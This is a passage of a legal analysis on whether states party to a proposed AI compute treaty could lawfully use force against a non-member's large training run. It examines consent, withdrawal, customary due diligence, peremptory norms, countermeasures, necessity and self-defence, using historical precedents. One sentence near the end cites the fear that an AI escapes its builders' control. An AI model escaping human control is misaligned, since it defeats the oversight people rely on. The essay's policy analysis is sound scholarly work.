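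Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, and cited the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee as its legal basis. Cyprus had signed the treaty with Britain, Greece and Turkey at independence. The treaty lets each of these three guarantors "take action" alone if joint action proves impossible, but only to restore the arrangements of 1960. Cyprus argues that "action" did not include military force, and that the clause would conflict with the UN Charter if it did. The constitutional order of 1960 was never restored, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island.

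The drafters of a compute treaty could avoid some of that dispute by expressly naming military attacks, as MIRI does. They would still face the objection that the Charter overrides the clause, and the risk that an attacker would go further than the members had agreed. Both problems arise even when the target state has consented, and State N has not.

### Whether consent survives withdrawal

Members can argue that a state that leaves the compute treaty consented to Protective Actions when it joined, but this argument works only if that consent survives withdrawal. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal frees a state from any further obligation to perform the treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise. MIRI's draft does provide otherwise, with no time limit.

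States accept treaty terms that outlast their membership. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a state leaves, and a British oil company brought a claim against Italy in 2017, the year after Italy's withdrawal took effect. A former member of the compute treaty could similarly owe continuing duties, such as leaving the seals in place on chips it had bought under supervision.

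A state's consent to being bombed is hard to preserve once it leaves the treaty. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's war in the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that the Congo could end its permission for Ugandan troops at any time without formalities. The members could reply that a former member of the compute treaty, unlike the Congo, had promised to keep its permission in force. But a government that has left and objects to the attack has clearly withdrawn its consent. If the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a clause that overrides this objection indefinitely may also be void. The members' case would probably be good during the notice period, when the state is still a party, and weak a few years later.

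The length of that period therefore matters. MIRI's draft sets it at twelve months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four, because the fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about that long. Finke wants members to have time to stay ahead if an outsider with enough chips begins to build. The shorter period protects members against State N but gives them less time to deal with a departing member while its consent is still in force.

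A treaty could instead leave out any right to withdraw. Finke notes that under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party usually cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. Members would then stay bound by their consent, though fewer states might join. Members might still try to leave under Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely trigger is a non-signatory with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members, so State N's training run could become a reason for others to leave. That argument would be weak under MIRI's draft, because Article 62 normally applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and the draft's several articles about outsiders clearly show that the parties foresaw this one.

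### Britain's seizures and the ruling in Le Louis

The closest historical parallel to attacking State N is Britain's campaign against other countries' slave ships. Britain banned the trade for its own subjects in 1807. While it was at war with Napoleon, its navy could lawfully search neutral ships, and it used this power to catch slave traders. *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (Helfman 2006) describes how Robert Thorpe, the chief judge at Freetown, let the navy go beyond this power by treating slave traders like pirates, as enemies of all mankind whom any state could seize. An agent for merchants in Havana counted more than two hundred Spanish ships lost this way.

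Spain and Portugal protested the seizures, and in 1815 a senior lawyer told the British government that no English court had ever recognized a right to seize genuine Spanish property on the ground that it was used in the slave trade. Britain then negotiated agreements in which it paid Portugal £300,000 and Spain £400,000 for the injuries to their subjects, and the two countries agreed to restrict or end the trade. Helfman argues that the seizures helped persuade them to negotiate. If so, unlawful force helped Britain obtain their consent, but Britain still had to compensate them.

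The courts faced this question in the case of *Le Louis*, a French ship that left Martinique in January 1816 to buy slaves in West Africa. A British vessel, the *Queen Charlotte*, caught it off Cape Mesurado, in what is now Liberia. The French crew fought back, and eight of the British and three of the French died. The court at Freetown condemned the ship, and its owners appealed to the High Court of Admiralty in London, which decided the case in December 1817.

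The Crown's lawyers argued that France had already banned the slave trade, that the trade violated the law of nations in any case, and that the ship's owners came to court with hands "stained with blood". According to Securing Europe's *The ‘melancholy transaction’. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817*, the owners' lawyer, Stephen Lushington, answered that it was the captors who had blood on their hands. He argued that the British had attacked a foreign ship over which they had no more authority than if it had been in the middle of the Baltic.

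The judge, Sir William Scott, was an avowed opponent of slavery, but he ruled for the slave traders. He held that all states have an equal right to sail the high seas, and that in peacetime no country may search another's ships unless they are pirates or a treaty allows it. The slave trade was not piracy, and France had refused Britain a right of search. The Crown had also failed to prove that French law banned the trade at the time. Scott warned against converting other nations "by acts of unlawful force", however good the purpose, and ordered Britain to return the ship.

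A compute treaty's members could argue that Scott's case differs from theirs. Scott stressed that slave traders did not alarm other countries the way pirates did, and Helfman reads the warning in Scott's judgment as applying only while Britain's own security was not in danger. Supporters of a strike on State N say that its training run endangers everyone, so their argument rests on self-defence rather than treaty law.

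### The Acts against Portugal and Brazil

After the ruling, Britain relied on treaties that let each side search the other's ships and on courts with judges from both countries. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, finds that these courts heard more than 600 cases between 1817 and 1871 and freed almost 80,000 people. Brito (2023), in *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, points out that the navy's freedom to stop ships depended on diplomats, who turned British power into legal rights against other states.

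The treaties left gaps because a slave trader could raise the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches. A committee of the US House of Representatives complained in 1822 that no one could end the trade while "a single flag remains to cover it", according to U.S. Reports' *Documents relating to the Slave-trade*. Supporters of a compute treaty have the same worry about a single state outside it. The committee first proposed a mutual right of search and later a worldwide rule treating the trade as piracy. Under this plan, two states would adopt the rule for themselves, and others would join until it covered every maritime power.

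Portugal was the largest gap in Britain's campaign against the slave trade in the 1830s. It had promised to end the trade north of the equator and had later banned the export of slaves from all its colonies, but traders still carried slaves to Brazil under its flag, and it would not accept the wider searches Britain wanted. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, argued that Portugal had broken its word for years. In August 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships and British courts to condemn them, without Portugal's consent. The House of Lords had rejected a first version of the bill, and opponents regarded the seizures as acts of war. Portugal signed a new treaty with rights of search in 1842, and Parliament lifted the measures against it, but many traders changed flags.

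Britain then turned to Brazil, which had agreed in an 1826 convention to ban the slave trade and treat it as piracy. For a time Brazil had also accepted British searches and joint courts. On March 12, 1845, it gave notice that the joint courts would close the next day, according to the preamble to the 1845 Act, reproduced in *Legislation on the slave trade*. Lord Aberdeen, now foreign secretary, replied that the piracy clause had no expiry date, so Britain could seize Brazilian slave ships and try them in its own courts. Brazil protested that it had promised only to punish its own subjects as pirates under its own law, and had not agreed to let every state treat them as pirates or to give British courts permanent authority over them.

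Brazil had the better argument. The word "piracy" in a treaty between two states does not by itself give one of them power to try the other's citizens, especially once the articles that allowed searches have lapsed. *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) describes Aberdeen as more concerned than Palmerston with keeping at least a "façade of legality".

The navy captured several hundred ships in the next five years, but the trade grew. The Foreign Office estimated that slave imports to Brazil rose from about 20,000 people in 1845 to 50,000 or more in each of the next four years. In the summer of 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and this time enforced it, and by 1852 imports had nearly stopped. Historians disagree about how much Britain contributed to this, since Brazil's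 government had its own reasons to end the trade, including planters' debts to slave traders and fear of slave revolts.

Lord Aberdeen had presented his Act as temporary, but it stayed in force until 1869, nearly two decades after the slave trade to Brazil ended. Brazil had asked Britain to repeal it once the trade was over. *A revogação do Bill Aberdeen e a Lei do Ventre Livre* (Ré, 2019) describes a bargain in the 1860s in which British abolitionists campaigned for repeal while Brazil's government agreed to move toward emancipation.

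When Britain used force against the Portuguese and Brazilian slave trades, it never claimed that its treaties with other countries bound Portugal or Brazil. It accused Portugal of breaking its own promises, much as a compute treaty's members might accuse a cheating member, and it treated Brazil as a state trying to escape commitments it had made. France had never agreed to searches, and in *Le Louis* a British court ordered a French ship returned. Britain was also acting before the UN Charter banned force and, until 1850, mostly at sea rather than on another country's territory. Supporters of a compute treaty can still fairly say that force, or the prospect of more of it, helped to end the slave trade.

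It was also selective. Slave traders used the American flag too, but Parliament passed no such Act against the United States, and Britain waited until 1862 for a treaty that let it search American ships.

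## Duties and peremptory norms that bind every state

A compute treaty cannot bind State N, but State N has duties that do not depend on a treaty. The members' best legal answer to the third-party rule is that State N's training run breaches one of these duties, so they need not accuse it of breaking the treaty. They could rely on the customary duty not to let serious harm spread to other countries. More ambitiously, they could claim that a peremptory norm forbids anyone from building ASI.

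### The duty to prevent serious harm abroad

In the 1920s and 1930s, a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington State, where it damaged crops and forests. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. The tribunal made Canada pay for damage and in 1941 ordered the smelter to control its fumes. It held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. It also required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, which the compute treaty's members would find hard to provide before any harm had occurred.

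In its July 23, 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice traced the modern duty to this award and to its own 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case. That case concerned naval mines, and the court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

The duty concerns conduct, so a state that takes proper care, known as "due diligence", does not breach it merely because harm occurs. A state must pass suitable laws, enforce them against private companies, seek out the relevant science, assess the risks of major projects in advance, and sometimes notify and consult the countries it might harm. The Court held that more dangerous activities demand more care, and that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. It also expects more of states with greater means. The duty includes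 precaution, so a state may not wait for scientific certainty before acting on plausible signs of serious danger.

These rules would probably require State N to license the run, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and talk to other governments. The harm that the treaty's members fear is as severe as any could be, so even a modest probability of it would call for great care, and a country with 10,000 advanced chips could hardly claim to lack the means. If State N took none of these steps, the members would have a respectable case that it had breached customary law.

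The treaty's members would still have to extend rules that courts have developed mostly for pollution, though the Corfu Channel case suggests the underlying principle is broader. Evidence is a bigger difficulty. In the climate opinion, the Court could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, and it called the specific risk "indisputably established". No scientific body of similar standing has found that a training run of a given size could kill people in other countries.

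### What the climate opinion means for outsiders

The part of the opinion most useful to a compute treaty's members concerns states outside the climate treaties. The Court held that customary duties are the same for every state, whether or not it has joined those treaties. A state that fully complies with the treaties probably meets most of its customary duties. An outsider may also meet them if it cooperates with the parties in an equivalent way. If it does not, it carries "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply with those duties.

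Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* gives the example of the United States, which is still bound by customary climate law after it leaves the Paris Agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries' Climate Obligations* (2025), written for American legislators, also notes that some of the duties apply regardless of which treaties a country has joined. Similarly, a state that withdrew from a compute treaty would still have a duty of care, even though the treaty's limit no longer applied to it.

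If nearly every country had joined the compute treaty, its members would have a serious argument that State N must either stay below 10²⁴ FLOP or prove that its run is safe. But the Court left outsiders more room. It said only that the parties' practice expresses an outsider's customary duties "at least in part", and it held that no state has to conclude a treaty, although all must make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action. State N could therefore refuse to join, explain its safeguards and still comply with its customary duties. Advisory opinions are also not binding, though governments and courts give them considerable weight.

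### The argument that states must already regulate extinction risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further than the Court in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (*Michigan Journal of International Law*, 2025). They argue that every state already has a duty to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

Druzin and colleagues begin their argument with the precautionary principle, which governments first adopted to protect the environment and later applied to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They conclude that it is now a general principle of international law, broad enough to cover AI. They acknowledge contrary authority, including a World Trade Organization panel's 2006 finding that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as general or customary law.

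Druzin and colleagues also invoke the right to life. This right is part of customary law, so it binds even states that have not joined a human rights treaty. It requires governments to protect people from dangers the state did not create, such as natural disasters and unsafe private businesses. The European Court of Human Rights applied this duty to Turkey after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people. The court expects states to regulate the licensing, setup, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues want governments to treat AI development in the same way.

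The danger need not be close. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. But the case offers their argument limited support. In 2022 the Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home and culture, but a majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

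It is also unclear whether State N owes this duty to people in other countries. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that a state can be responsible for serious environmental harm it causes to people abroad. The European Court took a narrower view in 2024, when it rejected a case six young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries over their emissions. The duty to prevent cross-border harm partly fills this gap, because State N owes it to other states.

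### Whether these duties amount to a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP

Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, their argument does not show that State N must adopt the treaty's limit. They expressly leave the form of regulation open, and the courts they rely on let each government choose its own means. State N could then meet its duty by banning large training runs or by licensing and supervising them.

Government practice also favors supervision over prohibition. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk" and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not prohibit the model. State N's run would be at that threshold. If customary law already banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the United States and China would have been breaking it for years, and no government has accused them of that.

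A duty of care is hard to express as a compute limit. A reckless project to train a model on data about deadly viruses might breach the duty at 10²³ FLOP, while a well-guarded weather model might comply at 10²⁵. Inspectors can check a compute limit more easily than a duty of care, but that does not show that states have already agreed to one.

Druzin and colleagues come closest to a ban when they discuss the burden of proof. They think it logical that AI developers should have to prove their products are safe, since developers have most of the information. Nobody knows how to prove that a much more capable AI would be safe, so this rule would stop many training runs. But they concede that the idea lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice also declined to read precaution as reversing the burden of proof in its 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the Uruguay River. The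 climate opinion later placed a burden on non-party states that do not cooperate, but those states have to show that their policies meet a standard of care, which is easier than proving that no harm could result.

The precautionary principle applies to the airstrike too. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized strong versions of the principle because they forbid both regulation and inaction, since both carry risks. He accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate, and Druzin and colleagues use this concession to support regulating AI. But if State N has nuclear weapons, bombing it also risks such a catastrophe, and the principle will not settle which of the two dangers governments should accept.

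If almost every country joined the treaty, and a body with the IPCC's standing found that runs above the limit carried a real risk of mass death, a court could reasonably treat the limit as strong evidence of what due diligence requires. The members would then have a good claim that State N was acting unlawfully.

### How a rule becomes peremptory

State N can choose how to meet its customary duties, and it may be exempt from a new customary rule if it objected early enough. A peremptory norm would allow neither that choice nor that exemption. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) sets out how to recognize such a norm and what legal consequences it has. The rule must already belong to general international law, usually as custom. States must also accept that it allows no exceptions and that only a later rule of the same rank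 can change it.

Many settled rules fail the second part of this test because states can waive them, which they cannot do with the ban on torture. For example, every government accepts that diplomats have immunity from prosecution, but a country can waive it for its own ambassador.

For a norm to become peremptory, the International Law Commission requires acceptance by "a very large and representative majority of States". A few holdouts cannot prevent such a norm from forming, but a majority drawn from one region or alliance would not be enough. A 2017 proposal before the Commission required only "a large majority", so the final text is stricter. Only states count toward the majority. Scientists' warnings and open letters can help explain why governments accept a rule, but they cannot replace that acceptance.

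The Commission's list, which it describes as incomplete, contains eight norms: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid, together with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. Even a persistent objector is bound by all of them. The Commission's conclusions are influential but not binding. In a 2023 draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's legal committee proposed only to take note of them and of the range of comments from governments.

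### What a norm against building ASI would need

The treaty's limit on computation could not become a peremptory norm in its present form, because only another peremptory norm can change a peremptory norm, and MIRI's draft lets the Director-General change the limit overnight. A broader rule, "do not build ASI", is a more plausible candidate. State N could accept that rule but deny that its training run would produce ASI, since the draft's contrary presumption binds only the treaty's members.

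Governments would also have to treat the rule as law and accept no exceptions, even for their own armies or for a country that feared its enemy would build ASI first. They are far from this, since neither the United States nor China supports even a ceiling on training. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, find that governments increasingly recognize catastrophic risks from AI, but that diplomacy on them remains slow and fragmented.

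In 1996, the International Court of Justice found no comprehensive customary ban on the use of nuclear weapons, although their effects on cities had been known since 1945. More than seventy states have since joined a treaty that prohibits the weapons entirely, but no nuclear power has joined, and the nuclear powers deny that the treaty reflects a rule binding on them. If states will not accept an absolute ban on a weapon they have seen used, it will be hard to get one for a technology whose dangers experts still dispute.

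The history of slavery is more encouraging. The slave trade did not violate the law of nations when a British court decided *Le Louis* in 1817, but today the ban on slavery is on the Commission's list, and no state could escape it by objecting. But that change took well over a century, and supporters of a compute treaty expect ASI much sooner. Governments adopted much of the modern law on genocide and human rights in the years after the Second World War, so an accident that killed many people and everyone blamed on AI might speed up a similar change.

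The members could not avoid the wait by treating State N's run as a violation of the existing norms against genocide, crimes against humanity or aggression. An ASI that killed everyone would destroy every national and ethnic group, but genocide requires an intention to destroy a group. Crimes against humanity require an attack on civilians, and aggression requires armed force by a state. A government that trains a model in the sincere belief that it is safe commits none of these crimes, even if that belief is foolish.

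### What other states may do about a breach

Suppose the members win all of these arguments and State N's run is unlawful. Some duties are owed to all states, so every state has a legal interest in them. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system is one of these, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere. A duty not to endanger all human life would have at least as good a claim to that status. Any state, including one outside the compute treaty, could then call on State N to stop.

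The Court cited Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility to explain what this allows. The International Law Commission completed the Articles in 2001, and courts widely treat them as a statement of customary law. A state that has suffered no harm itself can demand that State N end the breach, promise not to repeat it, and compensate the victims, but it cannot demand compensation for itself.

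Taking State N to court would be difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. The General Assembly could ask for another advisory opinion, but it waited 28 months for the one on climate change, and State N's run takes 29 days.

A state injured by a breach may also take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations toward the wrongdoer, such as those under a trade or aviation agreement. It must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Article 50 expressly excludes the use of force. The state taking countermeasures also bears the risk of misjudging the facts. If State N had met its duty of care, the countermeasure would itself be unlawful.

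It is less clear whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures on behalf of everyone. Article 54 preserves its right to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose because governments disagreed. State practice has since moved toward a broader right. In 2022, many countries that Russia had not attacked froze the Russian central bank's reserves, although some did not call this a countermeasure.

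| Measure against State N | Whether a breach by State N matters | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell it chips | No | Lawful unless a trade agreement forbids it |
| Suspending an agreement or freezing state assets | Yes | Open to an injured state, disputed for others |
| Interrupting the run by a cyber operation that damages nothing | Yes | Disputed |
| Destroying the chips with malware or bombs | No | Needs self-defence or the Security Council |

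The cyber operation in the third row is the most interesting for supporters of Protective Actions, because members might defend it as a countermeasure if it paused State N's computers without breaking them and State N really was in breach. An operation that wrecked the chips would be much closer to a bombing, and many lawyers would call it a use of force.

The International Court of Justice's judgment in the Corfu Channel case shows that one state's breach of a duty does not in itself give another state the right to use force. In October 1946, mines in the channel damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's permission and found 22 more mines. Britain argued that it needed the evidence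 and was acting in self-protection, but the Court unanimously ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. Britain had no right to send its ships in, even though Albania had breached the same kind of duty that the treaty's members would invoke against State N.

The second judgment concerned genocide, which a peremptory norm forbids. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. It said the duty can require a state to act beyond its borders, but that "every State may only act within the limits permitted by international law". The Commission's Article 41 likewise requires states to cooperate "through lawful means" to end a serious breach of a peremptory norm, and the Commission repeated this rule in 2022. A peremptory norm against ASI would therefore oblige other governments to help stop State N, but it would not permit them to bomb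 it.

### The plea of necessity

International law sometimes excuses a state that breaks a rule in an emergency. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began to spill its cargo. When other efforts failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, and the Commission later used the case to illustrate a state of necessity.

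Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity only if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The plea fails if the action seriously damaged an essential interest of the state it wronged, or if the state making the plea contributed to the emergency. Britain's case was easy because the *Torrey Canyon* was an abandoned wreck already leaking oil. The case against State N is harder because its data center is on its own territory, has people in it, and has not yet harmed anyone.

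The main factual dispute would be whether the danger is imminent. In 1989 Hungary suspended work on a Danube dam because it feared for the river's ecology and Budapest's water supply, and it later pleaded necessity. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997. It accepted that a danger can be imminent even if it is far off, but only if it is already "certain and inevitable" when the state acts. The Court found Hungary's fears too uncertain, and it noted that Hungary had other ways to respond and had helped bring about the situation.

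Someone who is sure ASI would kill everyone could meet this test by showing that State N's run would produce ASI. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could not, although a 5% chance of extinction is an enormous danger. This is a weakness in the law of necessity, which judges developed for much smaller disasters. Contribution to the emergency is also a problem for the likely attackers, because the United States and China host many of the companies that developed the methods State N would be using.

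Even if a state met every condition in Article 25, Article 26 rules out necessity and all similar excuses for breaching a peremptory norm. Some lawyers see a gap here, because the Commission's list of peremptory norms includes the ban on aggression but no ban on lesser uses of force. A single precise strike on an empty building might then be unlawful but excusable. However, the definition of aggression that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974 includes bombing another state's territory, and under it no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression. The Security Council may decide that an incident was not grave enough to qualify, but an attack that destroyed hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars would probably be too grave for that exception.

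### How a clause on force could void the whole treaty

Peremptory norms could be a bigger problem for the compute treaty than for State N. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Orakhelashvili points out in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC* that this rule denies such a treaty any validity. If MIRI's Article XII lets members commit aggression against outsiders, it conflicts with the prohibition of aggression, the first norm on the Commission's list.

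The International Law Commission states that a treaty in conflict with an existing peremptory norm is void "in whole", and that removing the conflicting clause cannot save the others. If Article XII conflicted with such a norm, the treaty's inspections, chip controls and limits on training would be void along with the power to attack.

A cheating member accused of running a secret data center could exploit this by claiming that the treaty was never valid and so it had broken no limit. Under the procedure the Commission recommends, it would have to notify the other states in writing and normally wait three months for objections. If they offered to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, it should wait for the outcome. The member might welcome this delay and the doubt about whether the treaty is valid.

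The treaty's defenders can argue, with good reason, that Article XII doesn't conflict with a peremptory norm. According to the Commission, a rule that seems to conflict with such a norm should be interpreted, as far as possible, to be consistent with it. Article XII begins with the right of self-defence, so a court could read it as permitting only attacks that the UN Charter already allows. The International Court of Justice has never declared a treaty void under Article 53 and would probably prefer this reading. The treaty would then remain valid, but it would give no additional power to attack State N.

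Drafters could avoid most of this risk by stating that every Protective Action must comply with the Charter, as the Antarctic Treaty requires of its parties' efforts, but they would then give up the claim to a new power. They could also put the clause on force in a separate agreement, so that a court could strike it down and leave the limits on training intact. The claimed power would then rest on the document most likely to be void.

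### Global public goods and the Kosovo precedent

Some defenders of a strike would accept most of this analysis but argue that the law is inadequate. Protection from a dangerous ASI is a global public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they help provide it. If a single country can destroy that protection, a system that requires every country's consent may never secure it.

Many scholars expected such problems to push international law away from consent. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, tested this expectation in antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing. He found that the law had stayed largely consensual, but that powerful states increasingly bypassed it through informal bodies and unilateral measures, which were often markedly hierarchical.

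The campaign against money laundering shows how this can work. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, then a group of mostly wealthy governments, published a list of countries it considered uncooperative. The list included Russia, which was not a member and had never agreed to the group's standards. Banks grew more cautious about dealing with the listed countries, and Russia changed its laws and joined the group in 2003. The compute treaty's members could put similar pressure on State N through banks, chip suppliers and cloud companies. Krisch's findings support this kind of pressure. They describe how states get around the need for consent, but they do not show that the law has come to permit force without it.

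NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 is the precedent for using force anyway. NATO wanted to stop Serbian forces from attacking and expelling Kosovo's Albanian population. Belgium argued at the International Court of Justice that the campaign was lawful and, failing that, excused by necessity. Most of its allies avoided a clear legal theory, and Germany had warned beforehand that the case must not become a precedent. Two days after the bombing began, Russia asked the Security Council to condemn it and lost by twelve votes to three. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate", reasoning that diplomacy had run out and that the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

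The members could make the same claim about State N. They would admit that the strike was unlawful, argue that the danger left them no choice, and hope that other governments would tolerate it. This is more honest than stretching the law, and it leaves the ban on force intact for later cases. But State N would still have a right to compensation and to its allies' help.

Kosovo is a weaker precedent than it first appears. Journalists and international monitors had documented abuses that were already happening there, whereas the case against State N would rest on a prediction. A training run also doesn't meet the first condition the independent commission proposed for any future intervention, which was severe and continuing human rights violations or the collapse of a state. China, which would help lead the compute treaty under MIRI's draft, was one of the three countries that voted to condemn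 the bombing. In 2000, a group of more than 130 developing countries rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. Five years later, UN members accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, but left decisions about force to the Security Council.

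## When the UN Charter permits force

State N's refusal to join the compute treaty gives nobody a right to bomb it, and neither would a breach of its other duties. The treaty's members would therefore have to justify an airstrike under the UN Charter. Since State N has not consented to an airstrike, the only possible grounds are self-defence, which a state may invoke on its own judgment, and authorization by the UN Security Council.

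### Armed attack, necessity and proportionality

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack", and the International Court of Justice interpreted that term narrowly in 1986. The United States had armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's harbors. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, and accused Nicaragua of arming rebels there. The Court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that sending weapons to rebels is not one. It also found that international law does not limit a state's armaments unless that state has accepted the limit.

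A training run is even less like an armed attack than an arms shipment is, because it involves no violence by anyone. Building a weapon is not an armed attack, so a training run would not count as one even if governments came to regard powerful AI as a weapon.

State N's position would change if it used its AI to shut down hospitals and power stations abroad. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if it does as much damage as bombs would. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) explains that a state defending itself may use different means from its attacker, so the victim could then bomb the data center. The manual is a restatement of the law that experts from North America, Europe and Israel worked out over several years, and it has no official status.

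Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers often trace both conditions to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels fighting British rule in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River and set the ship on fire on the American side. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. The British government accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

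Under modern law, as Graham describes it, force is necessary only if peaceful means would not end the attack, and a state must try those means if it realistically can. Proportionality limits the response to what will stop the attack and restore the victim's security, so the response may be larger than the attack if a smaller one would fail. Meeting both conditions does not justify force by the members unless they also show that State N has attacked someone, or that they may act before it does.

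### How early a state may act

Lawyers who read Article 51 strictly think a state must first suffer an armed attack, because the article applies only if one "occurs". *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, points out that even then self-defence involves a prediction, since force is necessary only if the attacker is likely to strike again. But in that case the first attack is evidence that the attacker is willing to strike, and State N has given no such evidence.

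Most governments that have taken a position would let a victim respond before the damage occurs. Under Graham's manual, a state may respond once the attacker has begun an act that will cause harm, such as launching a missile. The manual also reports support among states for acting slightly earlier, when an attack is imminent, but they disagree about what "imminent" means. Germany rejects strikes on a prospective attacker who has not yet begun an attack. France would act against a cyberattack that had not started if it was certain, about to begin and serious enough, but it does not accept preventive self-defence.

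A panel of senior statesmen that advised the UN in 2004 concluded that a threatened state may use force if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate (quoted in *Potentials of Anticipatory Self Defence*, 2024). For more distant dangers, the panel wanted governments to take their evidence to the Security Council. It warned that letting one state act alone against such a danger would mean letting every state do so.

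Australia, Britain and the United States have used a looser idea of imminence, often called the last window of opportunity. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney general, explained in 2017 that a state may act when an attacker is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and the victim will lose its last chance to defend itself if it waits, even if the attack is still some time away. These governments also consider how probable the attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether a later response would put fewer bystanders at risk. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed those factors in 2012 for attacks by terrorist groups. Graham notes that even states that accept anticipatory self-defence have not agreed on these factors.

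The US government went furthest in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It argued that a greater threat strengthens the case for acting early, even if nobody knows when or where the enemy will strike. The government called this pre-emption, but a doctrine that does not require an imminent attack allows preventive war. Few other governments accepted it as law. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its own legal case rested mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions.

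| When the right begins | What the target must have done | Whether a strike on State N would be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Once an attack has started | Launched it | No |
| When an attack is imminent | Prepared an attack that is about to start | No |
| In the last window of opportunity | Committed itself to an attack that the victim could not stop later | Only with proof of that commitment |
| Preventive war (United States, 2002) | Shown hostility and sought dangerous weapons | Possibly, if State N was hostile |

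### The claim that ASI anywhere threatens everyone

Article XII of MIRI's draft treats ASI development anywhere on Earth as a threat to every member, and states that self-defence may therefore have to be pre-emptive. Treating the threat as universal helps an attacker in practice, because a state that comes to another's defence normally needs the victim's request. If ASI threatens everyone, each member can say that it is defending itself.

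The claim resembles Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO's members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. But Article 5 still requires an armed attack, while MIRI's draft substitutes the development of a technology. The draft's members cannot widen Article 51 of the UN Charter by agreement among themselves. According to Graham's manual, every treaty on collective self-defence must be consistent with that article.

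Under the draft, members are also to presume State N's purpose from the size of its training run. A member that relied on this presumption would be citing State N's chips and an intention that the member itself had assumed. Graham describes almost exactly this as unlawful preventive force, in which the attacker relies on the target's means and presumed intent, without any conduct by the target that suggests a specific attack is coming.

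State N may not intend an attack. The main fear behind the treaty is that an AI will escape its builders' control, which would be an accident for State N. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and no government called it an armed attack by the Soviet Union. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) examines how far the rules on force depend on intention, which lawyers still dispute. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice asked whether Iran had aimed its alleged attacks at the United States, which suggests that intention matters.

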